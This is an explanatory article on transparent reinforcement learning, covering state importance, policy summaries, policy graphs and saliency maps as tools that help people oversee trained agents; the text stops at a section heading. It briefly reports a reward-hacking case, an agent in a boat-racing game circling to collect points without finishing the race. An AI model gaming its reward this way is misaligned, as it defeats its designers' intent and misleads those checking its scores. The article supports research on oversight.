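# Transparent reinforcement learners: analysing and reporting on what trained agents have learned

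## What a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what can be made visible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being shown the right action. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go, cool data centres and hold conversations. Today the trained agent is nearly always a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into a choice of action, and nobody wrote the rules those numbers encode. Researchers in explainable or transparent reinforcement learning try to find out what such a network has learned and report it in a form that people can use, especially those who supervise the agent.

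### The loop and its quantities

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, performs an action, then observes the next state and a reward. The loop stops at some end condition (the game is over, the parcel has arrived) or runs indefinitely. Mathematically, this setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

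The reward function is part of the task. Designers usually write it, though in some systems a second network, the reward model, predicts the reward that people would give. The reward scores what the agent did but does not specify what it should have done. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, $\pi(s)=a$, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action in each state, $\pi(a|s)$.

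Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the third step from now counts as 8.1, and the same reward on the thirtieth step counts as about 0.47.

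Chance plays a part in both the environment and the policy, so the return differs from one episode to the next. Two functions hold the averages. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Slightly rearranged, the definitions that Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use are

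$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

The value of a state now depends on the value of the states that may follow it. Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, exploits exactly this. After each step it applies the update that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

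The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the algorithm corrects.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. They can use it to simulate actions before taking any of them.

The algorithm determines which of these quantities a researcher can read directly. Early agents stored their policies in large tables, where anyone could look up a row. Interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so later agents used neural networks instead. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for every action and chooses the action with the highest, so researchers can at least read those values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is now more common, adjusts the policy directly,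 and its policy network outputs action probabilities but not the value of each action. Researchers cannot tell from either network's output why it produced those numbers.

### A robot at a junction

A warehouse robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction, where it can follow a short route past a spill on the floor or a long route that mostly avoids it. The short route has a Q-value of 4, the sum of +10 for the delivery and −6 for the expected penalty from slipping. The long route has a Q-value of 7, the sum of +8 for a later delivery and −1 for the small remaining risk. The robot takes the long route. Further on, in a plain corridor, it can keep to the left or to the right, with Q-values of 7.0 and 6.9.

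A person with ten minutes to check this robot should look at the junction. State importance turns that intuition into a number, the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value in a state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

This gives 7 − 4 = 3 for the junction and 7.0 − 6.9 = 0.1 for the corridor. Saulières traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996. Amir and Amir brought it into explanation in 2018 by using it to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people.

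*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) presents this definition alongside one by Huang and colleagues, who subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest. With two actions, their result is always half as large (1.5 and 0.05 here), so the ranking of states stays the same. With more actions, the ranking can change. If the agent at the junction had a third option, waiting for a cleaner, with a Q-value of 6.8, the first measure would still give 3, but the second would drop to about 1.07 because two of the three options would be nearly equally good.

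Where an agent has no Q-values, researchers can instead measure how concentrated the policy's probabilities are, using the negative entropy $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$. A higher score marks a more critical state. A state where the policy takes one of two actions 95% of the time scores −0.20, and a state where it splits 52 to 48 scores −0.69. (The 2024 paper prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which would reverse the ranking.) This substitute is weaker than it looks, because probabilities can be concentrated even when the choice hardly matters. A robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will always go left in the corridor, where almost nothing depends on the choice, so its probabilities are as concentrated there as at the junction.

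Even the original measure can pick the wrong moments. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to a small version of Pacman and found that, when the task was to eat, the important states were those with Pacman right next to the food. The formula works as intended there, since eating and walking away have very different values, but nobody needs guidance at that point. A large gap in value between good and bad actions doesn't mean that people find the decision hard to understand.

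### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A policy is harder to explain than an image classifier's output. The classifier returns one label for one picture, so someone explaining the label can ask which parts of the picture mattered and can usually check the label against a known answer, but someone explaining a policy can't rely on either method.

The agent's decisions are connected over time. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that existing methods for explaining deep networks explained a single decision by its input features, which does not suit a sequence of decisions. For example, if the spill lies around the corner, an image from the robot's camera at the junction, with the influential pixels marked, could be accurate and still leave out the reason for the detour. Conditions at one step can also influence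 later decisions, as in the irrigation controller described in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where today's humidity affects tomorrow's watering.

Rewards can arrive long after an action, and the Q-value combines them all into one number. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, point out that this makes value functions compact but obscures the timing of events. Ignoring discounting, the −6 for slipping could represent a 60% chance of a fall with a reward of −10 or a 6% chance of one with a reward of −100, and the fall could come in two seconds or two minutes. A warehouse manager would want to know which.

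A classifier learns from a training set that someone supplies, whereas an agent's own actions determine what it observes. Once the robot has settled on the long route, it stops gathering experience of the short one, so the Q-value of 4 may never be corrected, even if a cleaner mops up the spill. This also affects state importance, because the formula subtracts the lowest Q-value in the state. That value belongs to the action that a well-trained agent takes least often, so one of the two Q-values in the calculation is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

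Reading the reward function does not avoid these problems. Whittlestone and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game with points as its reward. The designers could read the reward function, but they assumed that points would go with winning. They were surprised when the agent drove in circles knocking over targets, which raised its score without ever finishing the race. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

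### The question in 2017, and how the method spread

Richard Mallah's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) is a long catalogue of research topics, prepared as input for a conference and published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In two sentences under the heading "Transparent Reinforcement Learners", Mallah calls for techniques for "analyzing and reporting on the models and policies of agents", predicts that these will matter more as reinforcement learning becomes more widespread, and adds that transparency may help a lot with informed oversight. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough information to judge an agent that may know more than the overseer does.

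The entry had little earlier work to build on and depended mostly on research still to come. It cites two 2016 papers for the techniques, "Graying the Black Box" and "Visualizing Dynamics", both by Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben Zrihem and Shie Mannor. It cites Paul Christiano's 2016 essay "The informed oversight problem" for the link to oversight.

The prediction that reinforcement learning would spread has held up well. Deep reinforcement learning grew rapidly after DeepMind's DQN reached human-level play on some Atari games using only the screen and the score. AlphaGo then beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. By 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues listed uses in data-centre cooling at Google, notifications at Facebook, electronic trading at J.P. Morgan, and robotics, though they still saw considerable barriers to large-scale use. They also expected problems with supervision, because a system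 that adjusts a building's energy use may make too many small decisions for anyone to practically review, even afterwards.

Developers next applied reinforcement learning to language models, fine-tuning them with rewards that reflect human preferences. This training treats writing as a series of decisions about which piece of text comes next. Cheng and colleagues judged in 2025 that explaining what it does to a model remained an open challenge. The gap matters because these models have many more users than any game-playing agent ever had.

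Research on explanation also grew. Bekkemoen (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies published over five years, along with ten earlier reviews. Saulières covers more than 250 papers, but his selection stops at 2024 and centres on agents in games, control tasks and robotics, so his survey is a better guide to those agents than to language models.

### What an explanation can aim at

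Saulières sorts this literature by what each method explains and how. He finds that methods explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action in a given situation. For the warehouse robot, someone might ask how it balances speed against the risk of slipping throughout the building (policy), why yesterday's 3 p.m. delivery took eleven minutes (sequence), or why it turned onto the long route at this junction (action).

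His "how" covers the form of the answer. For instance, people may understand a policy because it has a readable form such as a decision tree, because its states and actions make sense to them, or because they have a summary or visual analysis of it. Readable policies make up the largest group at this level, with 88 works. That number somewhat overstates the amount of work on explanation, since at least a dozen of the 88 aimed for performance instead.

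Two older distinctions apply to all three targets. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, adopted them from research on explaining classifiers. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, still presents them as the common scheme.

Developers can make an agent readable by design ("intrinsic" in the literature) by restricting it to a form such as a small decision tree or a short program. Or they can train an opaque network for the best performance and explain it afterwards ("post-hoc"). When a policy is readable by design, the explanation matches the agent because they are the same object. A post-hoc explanation has to be checked for fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the original policy does. A surrogate policy, a readable model trained to imitate the network, is a post-hoc explanation, though it is easy to mistake for a policy that is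 readable by design. Even if the surrogate is a clear decision tree, the network still chooses the agent's actions, and the two can disagree.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the turn at the junction, while a global explanation describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. Puiutta and Veith report that local explanations support trust in a single output and global ones support trust in the model. Someone who accepts a good explanation of one turn has learned little about what the robot will do in a different warehouse.

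Researchers disagree about how well these borrowed categories fit. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls them inappropriate for reinforcement learning and asks for a scheme that starts from the learning process itself. The complaint seems partly justified, because a delivery that went wrong over forty steps is neither one decision nor the whole policy, so it does not clearly fit the local or the global category. Saulières gives such sequences their own category, but his categories also overlap. A decision tree that represents the whole policy also explains each action through the branches that lead to it. He classes it as an explanation of the policy because that is the method's main product.

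## Summarising behaviour: maps of states, policy graphs and selected episodes

A policy summary is a short description or selection of behaviour meant to convey the whole policy. It spares a supervisor from watching full recordings of the agent, which can run to 120,000 states. In most of these states, as in the plain corridor of the warehouse, the agent's choice of action matters little. Researchers have summarised recordings by drawing maps and graphs of the states an agent visits and by selecting a few short clips. More recently, they have used a language model to write a paragraph about the recordings.

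### Maps of an agent's states

Both of the 2016 papers that Mallah cited study DQN agents playing Atari games, where grouping screens by appearance does not work well. In Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface for air. A player who surfaces with a diver aboard gets more oxygen, while one who surfaces without a diver loses a life, but the screens for these two cases differ by only a few pixels. A network that plays well has to distinguish them, so its internal activations may be a better guide to the situation than the screen image.

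Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box* (an extended version of the paper on Mallah's list), let trained agents play and saved 120,000 game states for each game. With each state they saved the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer, from which the network calculates the Q-values. They compressed these to 50 numbers, then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a plane, with similar activations close together. They coloured the points by measurable features of the game, such as the oxygen left or the bricks destroyed, and clicked through them to see which situations were grouped together.

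In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent stayed in one group of clusters of states until it had dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall. It then moved to other clusters, where it kept the ball above the bricks, a good place to score without losing it. Nobody had programmed the digging as a separate stage. One cluster contained states in which a bug in the game emulator let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

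The Seaquest map helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, compared with 100,000 for expert humans. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the big bonus requires six. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available. This suggests that the estimates never came to reflect the delayed reward for rescuing divers, which a developer can act on.

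Reading such a map by hand is slow and takes an experienced eye. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, replaced the reader with an algorithm. It sorts the points into clusters, assigning each state to the cluster that lies closest to it and to the states just before and after it in the same game. It then counts how often the agent moves from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, turns the counts into probabilities $P_{i,j}$, and draws the moves as arrows on top of the map. Of many candidate clusterings, Ben Zrihem and colleagues kept the one with the lowest entropy,

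$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{i,j}\log P_{i,j}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$. A cluster of 1,000 states that always leads to the same next cluster adds 0 to this sum. If it leads to two clusters equally often, it adds 693. A low total means a graph with few and predictable arrows.

In the 20-cluster Breakout graph, one cluster captured the digging of the tunnel without help. It led mainly to one other cluster, and its average image matched the digging. Other clusters led to many others and had blurred average images, so the graph left part of the play unexplained.

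Ben Zrihem and colleagues called their paper work in progress, and Zahavy and colleagues added numerical checks. They built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model. They also calculated each cluster's value from the graph alone by solving $v = r + \gamma^k P v$, where $r$ is the reward collected on the way to the next cluster and $k$ is the number of steps it takes to get there. (Both papers print the solution with a plus sign where this equation requires a minus.) These values were very close to the DQN's own averages. This match is better evidence that the graph fits the agent's play than the first check, because random clusters are easy to beat.

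Zahavy and colleagues then tried using the graph to decide when to take control from the agent, in an experiment they named "Eject Button". They built the graph from 100 recorded games and re-estimated its arrows separately from the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring games. They then traced 60 further games across the graph, matching each state to its nearest cluster, and marked a game for ejection once the agent's moves fitted the low-scoring arrows better than the high-scoring ones. Games that were never marked scored higher on average than the full set of 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

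So the graph can flag a bad game while it is still running. But nobody took over in this experiment. The gain comes from leaving the flagged games out of the average, so we cannot tell from it how many good games the rule would have interrupted, or whether a person taking over then could have saved the bad ones.

### Policy graphs and finite state machines

The abstract policy graphs that Topin and Veloso proposed in 2019 group states by features that people can read, so nobody has to guess from pictures what a group stands for, as they do with a cluster of activations. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes such a graph as a Markov chain over abstract states. Each node stands for many concrete states, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one node to another. For the warehouse robot, an arrow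 might run from "carrying a parcel, spill ahead" to "on the long route" with probability 1, and the manager could follow a whole delivery from node to node.

Grouping states loses information, because in a Markov chain the next node depends only on the current one. Suppose the robot's graph has one node for "in the main corridor". On half its visits there, the robot is carrying a parcel and heads for the delivery door, and on the other half it is empty and heads for the shelves. The graph would show two arrows of 50% each, so the robot's choice would look random, when it actually depends on whether the robot is carrying a parcel, which the graph leaves out. Zahavy and colleagues met the same problem in a small maze where an agent fetches a ball and returns. Clusters of positions mixed the way out with the way back until the researchers separated the two by hand.

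Some agents have a memory because a single observation does not contain all the information they need. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019) extracted finite state machines from these recurrent networks. Each machine has a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the action, and the current state and the next observation together determine the next state. To extract the machines, they trained small add-on networks that compress the agent's memory and observations into discrete codes, ran the agent with the codes in place, and recorded which code followed which. Merging codes that have the same function makes the machine smaller.

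Saulières classes both approaches as surrogate models. Nine of the 34 surrogate models in his survey are graphs. The original network still chooses the actions, so a clear graph is useful only if someone has checked its fidelity to the network.

### Selected episodes

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarises an agent's behaviour much as a highlights reel summarises an athlete's. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state from the agent's own Q-values. It adds states until the summary is full, then replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important state. Because viewers learn little from a single frame, the algorithm stores a clip of the states around each important one, then waits a set number of steps before it can add another. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including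 ten states after the important one.

The warehouse robot's summary has room for only two clips, and its route now includes a lift doorway with an importance of 1.5. On its first delivery, the robot passes the plain corridor (0.1), the doorway and then the junction (3). The corridor and doorway clips fill the summary, and then the junction clip replaces the corridor clip. On the next delivery, the spill has spread a little, raising the junction's importance to 3.1, so a new junction clip replaces the doorway clip and the manager is left with two clips of the same junction.

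A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, deals with this repetition by comparing each new state only with the clip in the summary that most resembles it. The second junction scene would replace the first, and the doorway would stay. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are, which is simple to define when a state is a list of numbers.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on people, using three agents trained to play Ms. Pacman for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The 40 participants, recruited online, watched clips of two agents at a time with the score hidden. They chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every participant saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, summaries of random moments, and summaries of the first moments of play.

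The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first moments, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In pairwise comparisons, HIGHLIGHTS had a statistically significant advantage over random clips only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir think the two weakest agents were too alike for people to tell apart from any summary, and that the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. The first moments misled people about that last pair, probably because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game.

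A second experiment with 48 people tested the diversity variant. It beat basic HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair of agents, with odds about four times as high, and made no significant difference on the others. The improvement may have come from a scene in the varied summary of the weakest agent where the ghosts caught Pacman, which participants often mentioned in their comments.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy in both experiments. For the pair of agents where HIGHLIGHTS improved most on random clips, people chose more accurately but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out. A supervisor's confidence that they understand an agent is therefore weak evidence that the summary worked.

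Importance is only one criterion for choosing clips. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio built separate summaries from six kinds of interesting moment, using clips of about five seconds, and compared them with a summary that had one clip of each kind. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), Huber and colleagues kept the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and laid saliency maps over them.

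### Showing where two agents disagree

Highlights are less useful for choosing between two competent agents. Both agents may give high importance to the same states and act the same way in them, so their highlights look nearly identical. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) therefore built a single summary from the states where the two agents choose different actions.

One agent leads, and at each step the algorithm checks which action the other agent would take. If the agents disagree, the other agent takes over for a few steps (five in one game, ten in another), and the algorithm records where it ends up. The algorithm then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader's actions determine which situations come up.

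This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and takes the highest in a state as that agent's value for the state. The two agents' values added together give $V(s)$. The importance of a disagreement is the gap between the states that the agents have reached after $h$ steps on their own:

$$Im = \left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

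where $L$ marks the leader's path and $D$ the other agent's. If two robots split at the junction and end up in places worth 1.5 and 0.9, the disagreement scores 0.6. Amitai and Amir look at the end of the path because agents often part over something trivial, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right, and meet again a moment later. The formula has a blind spot, though. A robot that crosses the spill without slipping and rejoins the other one at the same door scores 0, however large the risk it took.

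In the first of two studies, 74 people compared agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw the disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. Those who saw separate highlights struggled. In their comments, they pointed to one clip in which the best agent's frog hopped back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive.

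The second study asked 45 people which of two driving agents cared more about a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips did significantly better for one pair of agents, which Amitai and Amir attribute mostly to chance. The highlights of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which was the other agent's characteristic behaviour. Chance also affected the disagreement clips. In one comparison, an agent that valued distance drove fast in an empty lane and looked less considerate than it was. With only five clips, one unrepresentative clip can change what people conclude.

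### Summaries in words

People watching clips have to find the pattern in the agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it instead. The agent is first run for 50 episodes. A rule-based captioner turns each observation into a sentence about what is visible and where, and each action into a phrase such as "turn left". The language model is then given a description of the task, the log of captions and the reward so far, with an instruction to summarise the agent's policy concisely.

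The model (gpt-4-turbo) wrote ten summaries for each agent. To choose one, Admoni and colleagues converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the ten lists, and took the summary fifth closest to that average. They chose one from the middle of the ranking because summaries near the average tended to be general, while those far from it tended to describe details of particular situations.

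The test used seven agents in small grid worlds. Three had the same task, unlocking a door. One of these had a wide view, another could see only a 3 × 3 area, and the third acted at random. The random agent was included to show what the language model would write when there was no pattern to find.

Some of the output can be checked against measurements. The summary of the wide-view agent gave an average of 15 to 25 steps per episode, and the measured mean over 500 episodes was 20.25. For an agent that dodged moving obstacles and succeeded in every test episode, the summary described occasional detours or needless turns when obstacles stood close together, a weakness that the success rate does not show. Other statements go further than the log supports. The language model's output described the wide-view agent turning towards the nearest key or door, and suggested that it was minimising distance.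 The captions record the turns, but the distance rule is a guess, since other rules could produce the same turns.

Admoni and colleagues compared the texts with summaries by six reinforcement learning experts and reported substantial agreement and no significant hallucinations. In their user study, people preferred the texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well from the texts. These results are encouraging for grid worlds, where a few rules can describe everything in view. For a robot with a camera, the captioner would be much harder to build, and the language model can't include details that the captioner left out, such as a wet floor.

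### Summaries for teams

When there are several agents, a supervisor also needs to know which ones work together and in what order they complete tasks. This is hard to reconstruct when each agent follows its own policy, observes only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others. Boggess and colleagues summarise such teams with Hasse diagrams, in which each node is a task labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another.

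Suppose robot 1 fetches a ladder and then helps to lift a crate, while robot 2 clears an aisle and then helps with the same crate. The algorithm adds a node for each of robot 1's tasks and draws an arrow from the ladder to the crate. It then adds a node for the aisle, adds robot 2's name to the existing crate node, and draws an arrow from the aisle to the crate. Finally, it removes any arrows that other arrows make redundant. The diagram has two arrows pointing to the crate and none between the ladder and the aisle, because neither robot's record shows which of those tasks came first.

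The baseline method draws a separate policy graph for each agent. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, those graphs had 534 nodes in total, while the average Hasse diagram had 8. This comparison overstates the diagrams' advantage, since each diagram covers a single episode and the graphs cover 100. Every episode gave a different diagram, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes.

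For human readers, Boggess and colleagues turned the diagrams into a table of who does which task and a list of rules about order. They showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes and the likelihood of each, which only makes sense where plans recur. Twenty people, recruited through university mailing lists and aged 22.6 on average, used both this format and the separate graphs, and half started with each. They answered six questions per format, such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new format and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other six scales, which included understanding and trust.

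The study supports the table and the rules more than the diagram. It also points to a weakness of separate graphs, each of which highlights one agent's most likely sequence. Taken together, these sequences may not form the team's most likely plan, or any plan the team would carry out.

The same diagrams can be used to answer questions such as when agents 2 and 4 complete a certain task. The answer lists tasks with a known order as conditions that must be met first, and tasks with an unknown order as conditions that may need to be met first. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, where the agents' work was highly asynchronous, the method found 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. This answer reflects the uncertainty about task order, but a manager could do little with it.

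### How summaries mislead

HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance using the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may miss states that people would consider important. If the warehouse robot learned its routes before the spill, for example, it might still give the short one a Q-value of 7.5 against 7 for the long one. It would then drive into the spill. The importance of the junction would be only 0.5, so the doorway, at 1.5, would take precedence, and the error in the robot's Q-values would exclude the clip that the manager most needs. A similar problem may have affected Amir and Amir's own study, where people clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help as long as the agents do not share the same mistake.

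Situations that never come up during recording cannot appear in any of these summaries. If a person steps in front of the robot once in 1,000 deliveries, 50 simulated deliveries have about a 5% chance of including it. Even then, the event might not be selected for the clips. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) partly addresses this by adaptively searching possible scenarios for those that show how agents differ. The search can find rare cases sooner than waiting for them to occur, but only among the scenarios that someone has thought to include.

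Even after watching a well-chosen clip, viewers have to work out what the agent would do elsewhere, and they can do this in different ways. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem. Some viewers expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar scene, while others infer a goal from the clips and expect the agent to pursue it in new places. Suppose two managers watch a robot take the long route at a junction when there is a spill on the short one. Once the floor is dry, a manager who reasons by similarity would predict the long route again, while one who concluded that the robot avoids wet floors would predict the short one. Researchers can select clips that let a simulated viewer reconstruct the policy, but they first have to assume one of these ways of reasoning, and clips that suit the first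 manager may mislead the second.

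## Explaining single decisions: input attribution, reward components and counterfactuals

A clip of the warehouse robot turning onto the long route shows the manager what the robot did, but not why. To explain that decision, researchers can measure which parts of the input affected it, split its expected value by type of reward, or look for a change to the scene that would have led to a different action. The first method, input attribution, usually produces a saliency map, a picture of the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output.

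### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Early saliency maps for game-playing agents used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. These maps were hard to read, partly because changing pixels along the gradient tends to produce images the game would never show. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) instead blur one small region of the screen and measure how much the agent's output changes. In Pong, blurring the ball gives the network less information about its position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges that weren't in the original image.

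The blurred version of frame $I_t$ around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M(i,j)) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of that spot is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the set of scores the network gives the actions before turning those scores into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far with only the latest one blurred. If blurring the ball changes the score for "up" from 2 to 1 and the score for "down" from 1 to 1.5, the saliency is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this every five pixels to make a saliency map. Their agents also estimate the value of each state, so the researchers make a second map from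 the change in that estimate.

Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from ordinary video whether a strong Space Invaders agent was aiming at individual aliens or spraying shots at dense groups. The maps highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested aiming. In Ms. Pacman, where the agents played badly, the maps highlighted the corridors and not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero.

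Their interpretation of the Pong agent is less well supported. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle but not the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But these agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent could still have used the ball's position from earlier frames.

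The best evidence for the method comes from a test where the researchers knew the right answer. They trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" at the top that showed an expert's most likely action, and trained control agents on frames where those pixels were random. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them.

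Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two such agents playing Breakout. Without maps, 48.4% judged the agent with the hints to have the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the control agent. With maps, those shares were 25.8% and 58.1%. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. The hints were also easy to show on a map because they were all in one place on the screen.

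### Separating the chosen action from the others

A change in the agent's output may have little to do with the action being explained. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) give the example of a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move worse.

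Puri and colleagues want a feature to score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action $\hat a$ more than the others (specificity) and leaves the comparison among the other actions mostly alone (relevance). For specificity, they convert the Q-values into shares:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $b$ runs over all the available actions and $s'$ is the state without the feature. For relevance, they calculate the shares of the remaining actions among themselves before and after the change, and measure the difference between the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The saliency of feature $f$ combines both parts in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

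$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot at the junction could also wait for a cleaner, but a sign shows that the cleaner is busy. The Q-values are 7 for the long route, 4 for the short route and 2 for waiting. The parcel also has a priority label that adds 3 to the value of every option. Erasing each feature in turn gives these results:

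| Feature erased | New Q-values (long, short, wait) | Fall in the long route's Q-value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S[f]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority label | 4, 1, −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spill | 8, 10, 2 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Cleaner's sign | 7, 4, 6.8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The third column shows the measure that Iyer and colleagues used in 2018. It ranks the label first, although the label does not affect the choice of route. The combined score is highest for the spill and zero for the label.

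The low score for the sign is harder to defend. If the manager asks why the robot didn't wait, the sign is the answer, but the relevance term lowers its score because the sign affects one of the alternatives. The score also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward would change the shares and therefore the saliency, but not the robot's actions.

In a study with 40 chess players, Puri and colleagues measured how well people solved puzzles with different maps. The players solved 56.67% of puzzles with no map and 72.41% with the new maps. With maps by the method of Greydanus and colleagues they solved only 40.84%, and with maps by the method of Iyer and colleagues 24.60%. A poor map was therefore worse than none. (The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which its own figures contradict.)

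This study shows that the new maps point people to the pieces that matter for a good move, but not that they show how the agent found it. A second comparison has the same limit. Three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and the new maps matched their marks best. However, an engine could reach the experts' move by a different calculation, and a map that accurately reflected that calculation would score lower.

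### Dividing credit with Shapley values

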